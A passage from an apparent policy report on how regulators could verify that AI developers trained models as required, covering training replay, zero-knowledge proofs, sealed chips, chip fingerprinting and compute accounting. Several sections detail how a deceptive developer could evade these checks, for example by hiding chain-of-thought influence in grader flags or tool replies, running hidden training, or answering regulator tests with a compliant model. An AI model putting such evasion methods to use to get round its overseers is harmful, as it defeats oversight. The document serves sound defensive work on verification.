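Xia and colleagues get exact results with less overhead by requiring the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training took 13 to 50 per cent longer, with the largest slowdown on long texts. The checkpoints were small because they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

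A regulator may not have the developer's type of chip. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then choose a shorter stretch and repeat the request until the stretch was short enough for the verifier to check on its own. The verifier might miss a fault elsewhere in the segment, though, because it repeats only a small part.

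Hawkeye could remove the need for matching chips without slowing training down. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to three generations of Nvidia chips to work out how each one adds and rounds, then wrote programs that reproduce this arithmetic on an ordinary processor. The programs matched the chips on all 100,000 random small multiplications tested. But multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds, and at that rate a training step the size of Open-1B's would take roughly half a year. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the method into a working model, and they expect faster versions to be possible.

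*Training Witnesses* describes a way to check a training run without giving the verifier the means to repeat it. After every update, a program on the trainer's machine computes a short fingerprint of the weights by combining them in fixed proportions. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights in between. During training, the program also repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. In the researchers' tests, this reliably caught undeclared data that memorisation tests had missed.

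The program would have only a 1 per cent chance of repeating a dishonest update if the trainer cheated once, but a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one if the trainer cheated in 300 updates. The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own computers. The researchers scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter it. A developer that was merely cutting corners would probably not try to tamper with the program, but one determined to deceive, with a frontier company's engineers, might succeed.

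| System | Largest test | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 chips | About five times slower, plus hashing | One ordinary computer for each step |
| *Training Witnesses* | Pretraining a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | One processor core |
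| ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model for 300 steps | 13 to 50% more time at 7 billion parameters | 145 seconds for a 100-step run, stopping at the first false step |
| *OVIG* | Fine-tuning part of a 4-billion-parameter model | Little beyond storing checkpoints | Most of a 14% increase in total computing, with five verifiers each checking 5% of the run |
| Hawkeye, by Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications | None | 41 to 53 seconds for each large multiplication |

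All of these tests are far below frontier scale. Training Open-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold in California's law is 10²⁶, about 26,000 times as many. A fivefold slowdown would be very expensive for a frontier pretraining run, and frontier clusters are much larger and more complicated than a 48-chip cluster.

A law could limit the burden by requiring exact repeatability only in reinforcement learning, the stage that the example rule governs. Generating attempts often uses most of the computing in that stage. If developers keep the text of the attempts, only the grading and the updates have to be repeatable.

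### Replaying reinforcement learning

None of these projects tested reinforcement learning. Their models learned from fixed datasets, which a verifier can load again. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the data itself, so the developer has to record it as the run proceeds.

| Part of a round | What the developer must store | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | The full text of every attempt, the checkpoint that produced it, and all replies from tools and the environment | Whether that checkpoint could plausibly have produced the text |
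| Grading | The filter, the grader's code, any grader model's weights and random seeds, the exact inputs and the scores | Whether the same attempt gives the same input and the same score |
| Updating the weights | The attempts and scores in the order training used them, and the training software's full state | Whether these scores lead to the next checkpoint |

The verifier should test whether the checkpoint could have produced the stored text, as Prime Intellect did with its volunteers, rather than try to generate the attempts again. Reproducing them is harder because a model chooses each token partly at random, and a tiny rounding difference can change one token and then everything that follows.

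A re-run needs stored copies of the replies from tools, because a web search may return different results a month later. It also needs the attempts that earned low scores, because many training methods score each attempt relative to others at the same task. If a grader calls another company's model, its grading may become impossible to repeat once that company withdraws the model. A regulator could forbid such graders or accept that it can check only the stored answers.

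Repeating only the grading would take far fewer resources than repeating the updates, since the verifier would need neither the full model nor a large cluster. This check would still catch a careless developer, or one that cut corners but had committed to its log before discovering the leak.

Re-running only the grader would not catch a developer that deliberately logged clean inputs with the scores they would have earned, because the grader would reproduce those scores. The verifier therefore has to repeat both the grading, which connects the attempt to the score, and the update, which connects the score to the weights.

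A re-run is much more likely to expose a small forgery if it must match the original exactly. Suppose a deceiver ran reinforcement learning on the scale of the smaller Apertus model, with a million attempts in 480 rounds. Suppose the grader saw the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of attempts, as at OpenAI, and that this changed the score in 1 per cent of those. Only 150 scores would be false. A typical round has about 2,100 attempts, so a re-run that tolerated small differences could easily miss one false score. But if the false scores fell at random, about 27 per cent of the rounds would contain at least one, and an exact re-run of ten random rounds would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing the forgery.

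Even an exact re-run would miss a grader that read the reasoning but never changed a score because of it.

A more careful deceiver could hide the reasoning's influence in data that looks harmless. For example, a program might read the chain of thought and set a "format error" flag, which the developer then passes to the grader. The grader's input would contain no reasoning text, and re-running the grading and the update would give exactly the same results. To catch this, the verifier has to start from the raw attempt, re-run everything that prepares the grader's input, and read the code to see which inputs each program uses.

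A developer could also hide a departure from the mandated procedure in the tools' replies, because the verifier accepts them without checking. For example, a tool presented as running tests could read the model's reasoning and report a failure whenever it contained something the developer wanted to discourage. The verifier should therefore re-run the tools wherever it can, especially those whose replies affect the score.

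### Training outside the record

A re-run can test only the training that the developer recorded. Xia and colleagues therefore say that a successful audit covers the intervals the verifier checked and does not show that the whole training history was correct.

A developer could do the forbidden training before the first recorded checkpoint. Open-1B rules this out because its record starts from random weights, which anyone can recreate from a published seed. A record that covers only reinforcement learning could not rule it out. A developer could also do the forbidden training after the last checkpoint, but then the released model would no longer match the record, and a verifier with access to the released weights could discover this by comparing hashes.

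A separate training run is harder to find. A developer could train another model with a grader that reads the reasoning, then use the other model's answers as ordinary fine-tuning data for the model it releases. Every recorded step of the released model's training would still repeat exactly.

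## Can compliance be proved without revealing data and weights?

To re-run a stretch of training, a verifier needs the developer's data, code and weights. Developers are reluctant to hand these over, because a leak could help competitors and the data may include private or licensed text. Two technologies could let a developer keep all three secret and still show what it did. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that someone carried out a computation correctly, and reveals nothing else about it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that signs a statement, called an attestation, of what code it ran. The developer and verifier could instead run the checks on computers they both trust, which is simpler.

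### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe the procedure for fine-tuning a public model on private data:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, the starting weights and a list of rules, such as the learning rate and limits on certain kinds of data.
2. At each step, it proves that every example in the batch belongs to that dataset, without showing the example.
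3. It proves that it calculated the gradients and the new weights from that batch according to the rules.
4. It merges the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks this single proof against the published hashes and the hash of the finished model.

Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the training because the verifier can test the developer's calculations at random points. The developer encodes the numbers in the computation as polynomials, so each calculation becomes an equation between polynomials. Two different polynomials have the same value at very few points, so a false equation will almost certainly fail at a point picked at random. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that false arithmetic passes with a probability of at most m × d ÷ |F|, where m is the number of rounds in the check, d is the highest power of any variable, and |F|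 is the number of values the verifier can pick from, about 2²⁵⁴. This probability is negligible even with a million rounds.

These equations use whole numbers, but training normally uses rounded decimals, so the developer has to prove an approximation of ordinary training. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

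The verifier learns only the claim that was proved. Akgül and colleagues can prove, for example, that training used no more than a set number of items tagged as medical. The proof would still be valid if the developer had tagged medical records as something else. An auditor who reads the data can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about, which is how the successful teams in Anthropic's 2025 experiment found the hidden objective.

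### How far the proofs are from a frontier run

According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the first practical system appeared in 2023 and handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical method. That same year, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved each update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) then introduced Kaizen, which merges the proofs of successive steps. Kaizen's proofs took much longer to produce, but a verifier could check them in about a tenth of a second, however long the training had lasted.

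Liao and colleagues have proved training steps on larger language models than anyone else so far, with up to 13 billion parameters. They used LoRA, and each step covered a single training example.

| System | Largest test | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, by Sun and colleagues (2023) | 10-million-parameter network | One training step | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) | 10-million-parameter image classifier | Training up to the latest step, on 16 images a step | 22 minutes a step at first, later about 15 |
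| zkLoRA, by Liao and colleagues (2025) | 13-billion-parameter language model | One LoRA step on one example | Up to 249 seconds, plus up to 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues (2025) | Language model of unstated size | A whole LoRA fine-tuning run | 17 to 31 seconds a step |
| zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues (2026) | 13-billion-parameter language model | A test of the finished model | 131 seconds, plus commitments |

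At the speed reported in zkLoRA, proving a frontier training run would take one Nvidia A100 chip roughly 16 million years, or 100,000 chips 160 years. This estimate assumes a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, and 2,048 tokens per example in the zkLoRA test. At six operations per parameter per token, a step on the 13-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, and proving it took one A100 about 800 seconds.

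Even this is optimistic, because LoRA leaves most of the weights unchanged. Full training changes all of them, so the developer would need a new cryptographic commitment to the whole model after every step. In Liang and colleagues' tests, each commitment took more than two minutes per billion parameters on one chip. At that rate, committing to a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half per step.

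A reinforcement learning run can be much smaller. At the zkLoRA rate, proving updates on a million attempts would take 1,000 chips about nine days, if the developer used LoRA and the attempts were no longer than Liao and colleagues' examples. That may be affordable, but none of these systems has been used to prove a reinforcement learning run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, an August 2026 survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, still lists as an open question which statements about modern training are both useful and feasible to prove.

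Liang and colleagues consider proving the full training of a large language model to require too much computation, so their method proves a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves how the committed model scored. Because the questions come after the commitment, the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The reported proving times are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, so a complete proof might take longer. The method could help establish model identity, but as with other tests of a finished model, a good score does not show what the graders read.

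### Sealed chips

A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the people who administer it. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When a program loads, the hardware hashes it and later signs the hash, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can confirm which program ran.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system for attesting training on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. It works as follows:

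1. The Intel processor hashes the software in a sealed virtual machine and starts it.
2. That software checks that the Nvidia chip is genuine and in its sealed mode, then opens an encrypted link to it.
3. The software trains the model. If the dataset is too large for the sealed memory, it hashes each record as it reads it, because someone could otherwise change the files after an earlier check.
4. It also hashes the settings and the finished model, and the processor's signing system signs all the hashes.
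5. The verifier checks the signature, compares the software and chips with approved versions, and compares the other hashes with the developer's declaration.

The researchers used this system to train a model with 124 million parameters and to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion. They report that it added less than 11 per cent to the time for common operations. That figure is relative to a machine already running in sealed mode, so the slowdown compared with an ordinary machine would be larger. Hashing records one at a time can also be slow. An analysis of a large text collection took 577 minutes with these checks and 332 without them.

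An audit can also run inside a sealed environment. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads its model and the auditor loads its test code and data, without either having to show the other what it loaded. The hardware then signs the result for publication.

The H100 is the main AI chip in the published work, and Google's and Microsoft's clouds both support chips with sealed execution. But renting a sealed machine is different from getting an attestation from a company's AI service. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers customers sealed execution when they query a model.

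Scale is another obstacle, because a frontier run uses thousands of chips. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) reported that sealed mode did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips, though Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. That assessment relied on an earlier report, so newer chips may have partly removed this limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted output from only one chip in a run might give auditors too little information.

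Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken protections of this kind. A developer that owns the machine has the same access and can work on it in private for months. If it extracted the signing key, it could sign a false statement that an approved program had run. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation still falls well short of what would be needed to withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

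A careless developer has no reason to attack its own chips, and one that cuts corners probably wouldn't go that far, so attestation should still be useful against both. If a developer is determined to deceive, the regulator would need someone else to guard the machines or a way to inspect the chips for tampering.

### A smaller proof for the example rule

A developer can prove something useful about the example rule without proving the whole run. The proof has to cover only the filter and the grader. Write each attempt as a pair (r, a), where r is the chain of thought and a is everything the grader may see. The developer would prove this statement about every attempt in its committed log:

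score = G(F(r, a)), where F(r, a) = a

F is the approved filter and G is the approved grader. If the statement is true, changing r cannot change the score. Redwood's test checks this for particular examples by rewriting the reasoning and grading the attempt again, whereas the proof would cover every possible chain of thought.

Deleting text and comparing an answer with a known solution take very little computation, and the proof needs neither the trained model's weights nor any gradients. If the grader is an ordinary program, the developer could instead run both it and the filter in the sealed area of a standard processor, without sealing the training cluster. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, using attestation to show that a particular safety program ran.

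Scores take longer to prove when the grader is itself a language model. At Liang and colleagues' rate of 131 seconds for 512 tokens, proving a 13-billion-parameter grader's scores for a million short attempts would take one chip about four years. Proving 3,000 scores, chosen at random after the developer had committed to its log, would take about four and a half days. If a fault affected one attempt in 1,000, that sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected attempt. A sealed chip could cover every attempt with much less computation.

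The proof would not show that this grader was the only one used. A developer could get a genuine score from the approved grader, then add a penalty from a second grader that had read the reasoning. As with a falsified log, re-running some of the weight updates with only the proved scores should reveal this.

Reasoning might also reach the grader through another field. A filter that recognised only one of Apertus's two forms of reasoning marker could pass reasoning marked in the other form to the grader as part of the answer. The proof would still be valid, because the filter would have run as approved. A developer could exploit the same weakness by copying a summary of the reasoning into the answer, or into a tool's reply, before the attempt reached the filter.

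For some tasks, a stricter filter would largely solve this problem. It could pass on only an answer in a fixed format, such as a single number, instead of deleting whatever looks like reasoning. This would work for many mathematics problems but not for office tasks, where the grader has to read a whole document. For those tasks, the developer could load its log into a sealed environment with the regulator's search program, which would report only how many grader inputs contained reasoning. The search would find copied text but could miss a paraphrase.

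The raw attempts must also be genuine. Commitments like those Prime Intellect collected from its volunteers could help show that the declared checkpoint produced the attempts, but the developer would have to seal or prove that step too.

### A cluster that both sides trust

According to Ansari, Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested using a neutral cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. They could choose and inspect the machines together and disconnect them from the internet. The developer would bring the data, code and checkpoints for the segments the verifier had selected, and the verifier would bring its own checking software. They would release only an agreed result, such as whether each segment passed and how much it differed from the record.

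This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, because the cluster only has to re-run a sample of the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that its method, in which an auditor repeats the training, was about 220 times more efficient per step than Kaizen. The cluster can also run unplanned checks, such as a new search of the graders' inputs after another company reports a leak.

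| | Zero-knowledge proof | Sealed chip | Jointly trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 220 times that of re-running, for a small network | Under 11 per cent extra time in small tests, plus the slowdown from sealed mode | Re-running a sample, plus a secure site and staff |
| What the verifier must trust | Standard cryptography | The manufacturer, and that nobody has tampered with the chip | The machines, the site and the people who run it |
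| Maturity | Single LoRA steps on a 13-billion-parameter model | LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip | Existing hardware, but both sides must agree on a site and rules |

A secure room at the developer's offices would be easier to arrange and would keep the weights on site. But if the developer supplied the computers, it could alter what they displayed, so the verifier should at least run the checks on its own machine.

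A trusted operator could also run the training on the developer's behalf. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small platform that does this. Users can upload data and settings but not their own code, and the platform runs only approved training procedures and signs a record of each job. It currently handles simple classification and regression tasks. A frontier developer would probably object to the restriction on code, because its engineers change their training code constantly.

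Organisations with sensitive data already rely more on institutions than on cryptography. Allen and colleagues give the example of hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on their combined patient records. A sealed environment could keep the records private, but such organisations now generally use ordinary cloud services with contracts, access controls and logs, and trust the provider.

Frontier weights would make a shared cluster an attractive target for thieves, and a developer may not trust a government to protect the weights. For the example rule, the developer could reduce the risk by at first bringing only the log and the graders. The verifier would ask for checkpoints only when it needed to confirm that the logged scores were the ones used in training.

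## How can a regulator know that no training was left out?

A verifier on a trusted cluster can test only the training that the developer submits. Every step of that training might follow the example rule while the developer breaks the rule elsewhere.

The developer could secretly train a second model with a grader that reads its reasoning, then fine-tune the released model on the second model's answers. It could resume reinforcement learning after the check, and a parser in a new environment might accidentally pass the reasoning to the grader. Or it could keep a compliant model for inspections and serve customers a different one, trained with a grader that read its reasoning.

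Later training and substitution both leave the model in use with different weights from the ones the regulator checked, so a single comparison of the weights can reveal either. A hidden run is harder to rule out because proving that something does not exist can take a great deal of evidence, as *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out. But training needs chips, and a developer has a limited number of them. The more of the chips' activity the developer can account for, the less computing could have gone into a hidden run.

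### Fingerprints from the chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal uses the chips themselves to record training:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each AI chip, starting from the factories that make them.
2. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory.
3. The firmware hashes the copy. It stores this fingerprint on the chip, where the developer cannot change it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
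4. The developer reports each fingerprint together with a hashed training transcript that explains it.
5. The regulator re-runs part of that training on a trusted cluster and checks that the result is close to the copied weights.
6. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering.

The copies have to be made at random moments because a developer that knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each one. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it. But that part still has millions or billions of numbers, and a different training run would almost certainly not produce the same ones.

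A hidden run would therefore leave fingerprints that don't match any declared transcript. The developer would have to tamper with the chips to remove them. Shavit accepts that a developer with enough skill and unlimited access to its own chips could do this, but expects most such attacks to cause physical damage that an inspector would notice.

Under the example rule, the transcript of each reinforcement learning run would have to include the graders' inputs. A fingerprint stops the developer from leaving out the run, though it does not show what inputs the graders received. The fingerprint might also reveal an undeclared grader if that grader is a language model, because its weights have to be in some chip's memory. A grader that is an ordinary program would have no weights to detect.

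Parts of the design are unfinished. The firmware has to know where in memory the weights are, which varies from one training program to another. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish this work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from logging at first, and a developer could use them for a hidden training run.

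### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Shavit gives a formula for s, the number of chips to inspect in each round:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T), where q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ))

Here *p* is the desired probability of catching the run, *H* is the run's size in operations, and *T* is its length in days. The developer owns *C* chips, each of which can do *a* operations per day and saves an average of *f* fingerprints per day. Inspectors come every *Tₘ* days.

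The quantity q is the chance that inspecting one chip exposes the run. Its first part is the share of the developer's chips that the run needs, and its second part is the chance that a chip in the run has saved at least one fingerprint. The rest of the formula follows the same reasoning as random sampling of graders' inputs.

Suppose a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips hides a training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the threshold in California's law. Each chip can do about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the run needs about 49,000 chips for 30 days, or 49 per cent of the total. If each chip saves an average of 0.1 fingerprints a day, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one during the run. Multiplying 0.49 by 0.95 gives q = 0.466. For a 90 per cent chance of detection with monthly inspections, the formula gives 3.7, so inspectors need to examine four chips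 a month.

That makes 45 chips a year without rounding, or 49 with four every month. Shavit's table gives 60 for the same case. The difference probably comes from replacing ln(1 − q) with −q, a common approximation that is accurate only when q is small and that gives exactly 60 here.

These figures include only fingerprints saved after the run passes size H, because Shavit had in mind rules that apply only to runs above a certain size. Strictly, they are for a run that continues for another 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations past H. The example rule applies to runs of any size, so any fingerprint from a hidden run that broke it would count.

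A developer can do little to avoid detection by changing how many chips it uses. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each round of inspection is less likely to find one of those chips, but there are more rounds. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time does not help either, because the total number of fingerprints stays about the same.

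Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which about 121 chips could do in a month. Catching a run of that size among 100,000 chips would take about 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor the world's chips. Catching a run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million faster chips would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors for nuclear sites in 2021.

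### When the violation is a short job

A breach of the example rule could be far smaller than a frontier pretraining run. The table applies the formula to several hidden runs by a developer with 100,000 chips, with the same logging rate and a 90 per cent chance of detection.

| Hidden run | Chips used | Inspections needed that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations over 30 days | 49,000 | 4 |
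| A tenth of that size, over 30 days | 4,900 | 49 |
| The size of Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning, over 21 days | 224 | About 1,170 |
| The size of GPT-3, over 30 days | 121 | About 2,000 |
| A fine-tuning job lasting one day | 1,000 | About 2,400 |

The one-day job would leave only about 100 fingerprints across all the developer's chips. If the chips saved a fingerprint every day instead of every ten days, inspectors would need to examine only about 360 chips. But saving a fingerprint pauses the chip, and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it.

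Inspectors have to search this hard only if the developer hides its fingerprints. If the chips send each one directly to the regulator's server, all 100 will arrive and the developer will have to explain them. A careless developer that forgot to declare a run would then discover its mistake. A developer that cut corners probably wouldn't tamper with its chips. A developer determined to deceive the regulator might, and it would be most likely to escape the inspectors if the job were short.

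Shavit does not claim that the design can police small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models. Some of this training can run on gaming computers, and Shavit considers it unacceptable for governments to monitor them.

A regulator could try to control the weights instead. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might encrypt a frontier model so that only monitored chips could decrypt it. They propose this for tracking where a model is used, but it would also make secret fine-tuning harder, since that would require a monitored chip. It would not help if someone had copied the weights before the developer encrypted them.

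### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting tests whether a developer had enough spare computing power for a hidden run. The verifier adds up the computing that the declared jobs needed and compares the total with the computing the developer's chips actually did. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

One is to count the hours that the chips were active, for example with an electricity meter on each server, and subtract the hours that the declared jobs should have taken:

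chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and around 50 per cent is common in training.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, that run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours and leaves 1.6 million unexplained. At 40 per cent, it accounts for 6.9 million and leaves 0.3 million unexplained.

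If the verifier assumes 40 per cent utilisation but the developer achieved 50, the developer could hide about 1.4 million chip-hours, 12 times what Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning used. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent but an honest developer managed only 40, the developer will face suspicion over hours it spent on the declared run. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation and, if necessary, helping honest developers to reach it.

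A verifier could also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips did 1.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier would have to work out how much of the extra was genuine repetition.

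Temperature and the type of calculation also affect how much work a chip does per unit of power. Meta found that the speed of training its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. For the 10,000 chips above, that variation amounts to 72,000 to 144,000 chip-hours a month. Olmo 3.1's extra reinforcement learning took about 113,000 chip-hours, so a run of that size could go undetected within this normal variation.

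The verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern expected from each declared job. A hidden job might show up as a stretch that fits none of these patterns. But Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might do a job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern, then use the chip-hours it saved for something else.

Splitting a large training run into many small jobs would not necessarily hide it. Harack and colleagues note that if the run is split into a thousand pieces, a verifier who checks small jobs at random should find some of them. A single short fine-tuning job is easier to miss because the verifier has only one job to find.

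*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing estimates with exact records. A dedicated processor would issue a receipt for each job, and the receipts would have to account for the data centre's full capacity, including time when chips were idle or switched off. The developer could then prove, without revealing what its jobs were, that none of them belonged to a forbidden run.

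All these methods depend on knowing which chips the developer uses, including any it rents from a cloud company. Governments have trouble keeping track of chips today. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that catching smugglers requires tracing chips through many countries and companies, and that the American agency responsible has very limited resources. A regulator could probably find most of the chips in its own country, because large data centres are hard to hide. But Baker and colleagues caution that a developer could combine a little unexplained computing in a known data centre with a few chips elsewhere.

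### Is the model in use the one that was checked?

If inspectors can access the computers that run the released model, they can hash its weights and compare the result with the hash of the final audited checkpoint. A regulator could certify a hash instead of a product name, and require a new transcript whenever the hash changes.

An honest developer may fail this comparison too, because companies often convert a model to less precise numbers so that it runs faster. The inspector then has to repeat the conversion on the audited checkpoint and hash the result.

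A regulator could use the chip fingerprints to make the comparison routinely. A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so a copy of the weights from a chip serving customers should exactly match part of the audited model. Sealed chips could instead attest to the hash of the model they have loaded.

A regulator without access to those computers could send the same questions to the public service and to a copy of the audited model. If the service reveals the probability it gave each word, the probabilities from the two should match apart from small rounding differences. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests from the questions or the sender's internet address, and answer them with the compliant model. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test in much the same way. Testing the public service would also miss any model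 that the developer uses only internally.

Real conversations are better evidence. The developer would commit to a log of its model's answers. The regulator would then pick some at random and test whether the audited weights could have produced them, as Prime Intellect did with its volunteers' attempts. If another model had written 5 per cent of the answers, a random sample of 59 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of that model's answers. The conversations may be private, so the regulator should run the test on a trusted cluster.

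### What chips can record in 2026

Some of the necessary hardware exists. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google have built or announced chips with a sealed mode. The sealed mode includes secure boot, which stops a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Shavit's design requires secure boot to prevent a developer from replacing the logging firmware. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers could break the current versions.

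Chips also produce readings of their temperature and power use, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. A regulator could use some of these readings for compute accounting, but the readings do not show which weights a chip was training.

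The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted sealed execution with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used it to run confidential safety tests on a model, which is easier than logging how a developer trained it.

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The act would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. In November 2026, Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

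The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The tracking technology measures how long a chip's signals take to arrive. Its developers have already demonstrated it on H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

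The Act would do little to enforce the example rule. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to an American developer's domestic data centres. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that postponed more intrusive measures, such as reporting on how chips are performing, until after a feasibility study.

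The bill could still help regulators build a register of chips. It allows on-site inspections as one way to verify location, but requires only that they be "periodic". Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived, so visits should be random or at very short notice.

### Could regulators manage with existing hardware?

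In a 2025 Oxford report on agreements between countries, Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about what data centres compute, which would include the example rule, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They find that existing hardware is enough to verify some other agreements, such as one to pool computing for a shared project.

Two methods have been proposed for showing that no training was left out. One relies on the sealed mode that some chips already have. The other adds network devices that hash all data passing between machines, so the developer cannot later change its account of what the chips exchanged. In both cases, a jointly trusted cluster would check the developer's records against the hashes.

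Harack and colleagues think that engineers might design, build and install network devices within months, but that new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. A national regulator might move faster than they estimate for rival countries because it can order a company to admit inspectors, though it would still need someone to build the devices.

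The extra devices would also solve part of the problem of older chips. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's design requires. Governments may be unable to upgrade those chips or even find them. The older chips will matter less as faster ones replace them, but a short fine-tuning job does not need the newest hardware. Baker and colleagues note that network devices and power sensors can be added to chips already in use.

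Cost is another objection. Developers would pay for pausing training, storing checkpoints that may each take up terabytes, and re-running selected segments. Shavit thinks they would accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent. They might object more to keeping a transcript for every job on the monitored chips, even brief experiments. This would be necessary because a regulator cannot tell from a fingerprint alone whether it came from a large run or a small one.

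Governments could also misuse chip monitoring. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. A system that reports on chips could later be extended to switch them off. Foster, for example, plans a stricter bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and that licence would be verified before they could connect. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. Shavit's system would limit what the regulator learns by sending it only hashes and running the checks on a trusted cluster.

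Finally, the regulator has to trust the chipmaker, which writes and signs the firmware. A chipmaker that colluded with a developer could add a hidden way to turn off the logging. Google could do this alone, because it designs its own AI chips and trains frontier models on them. Shavit recommends publishing the designs of the security components so that outsiders can look for such flaws, and reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one open design.

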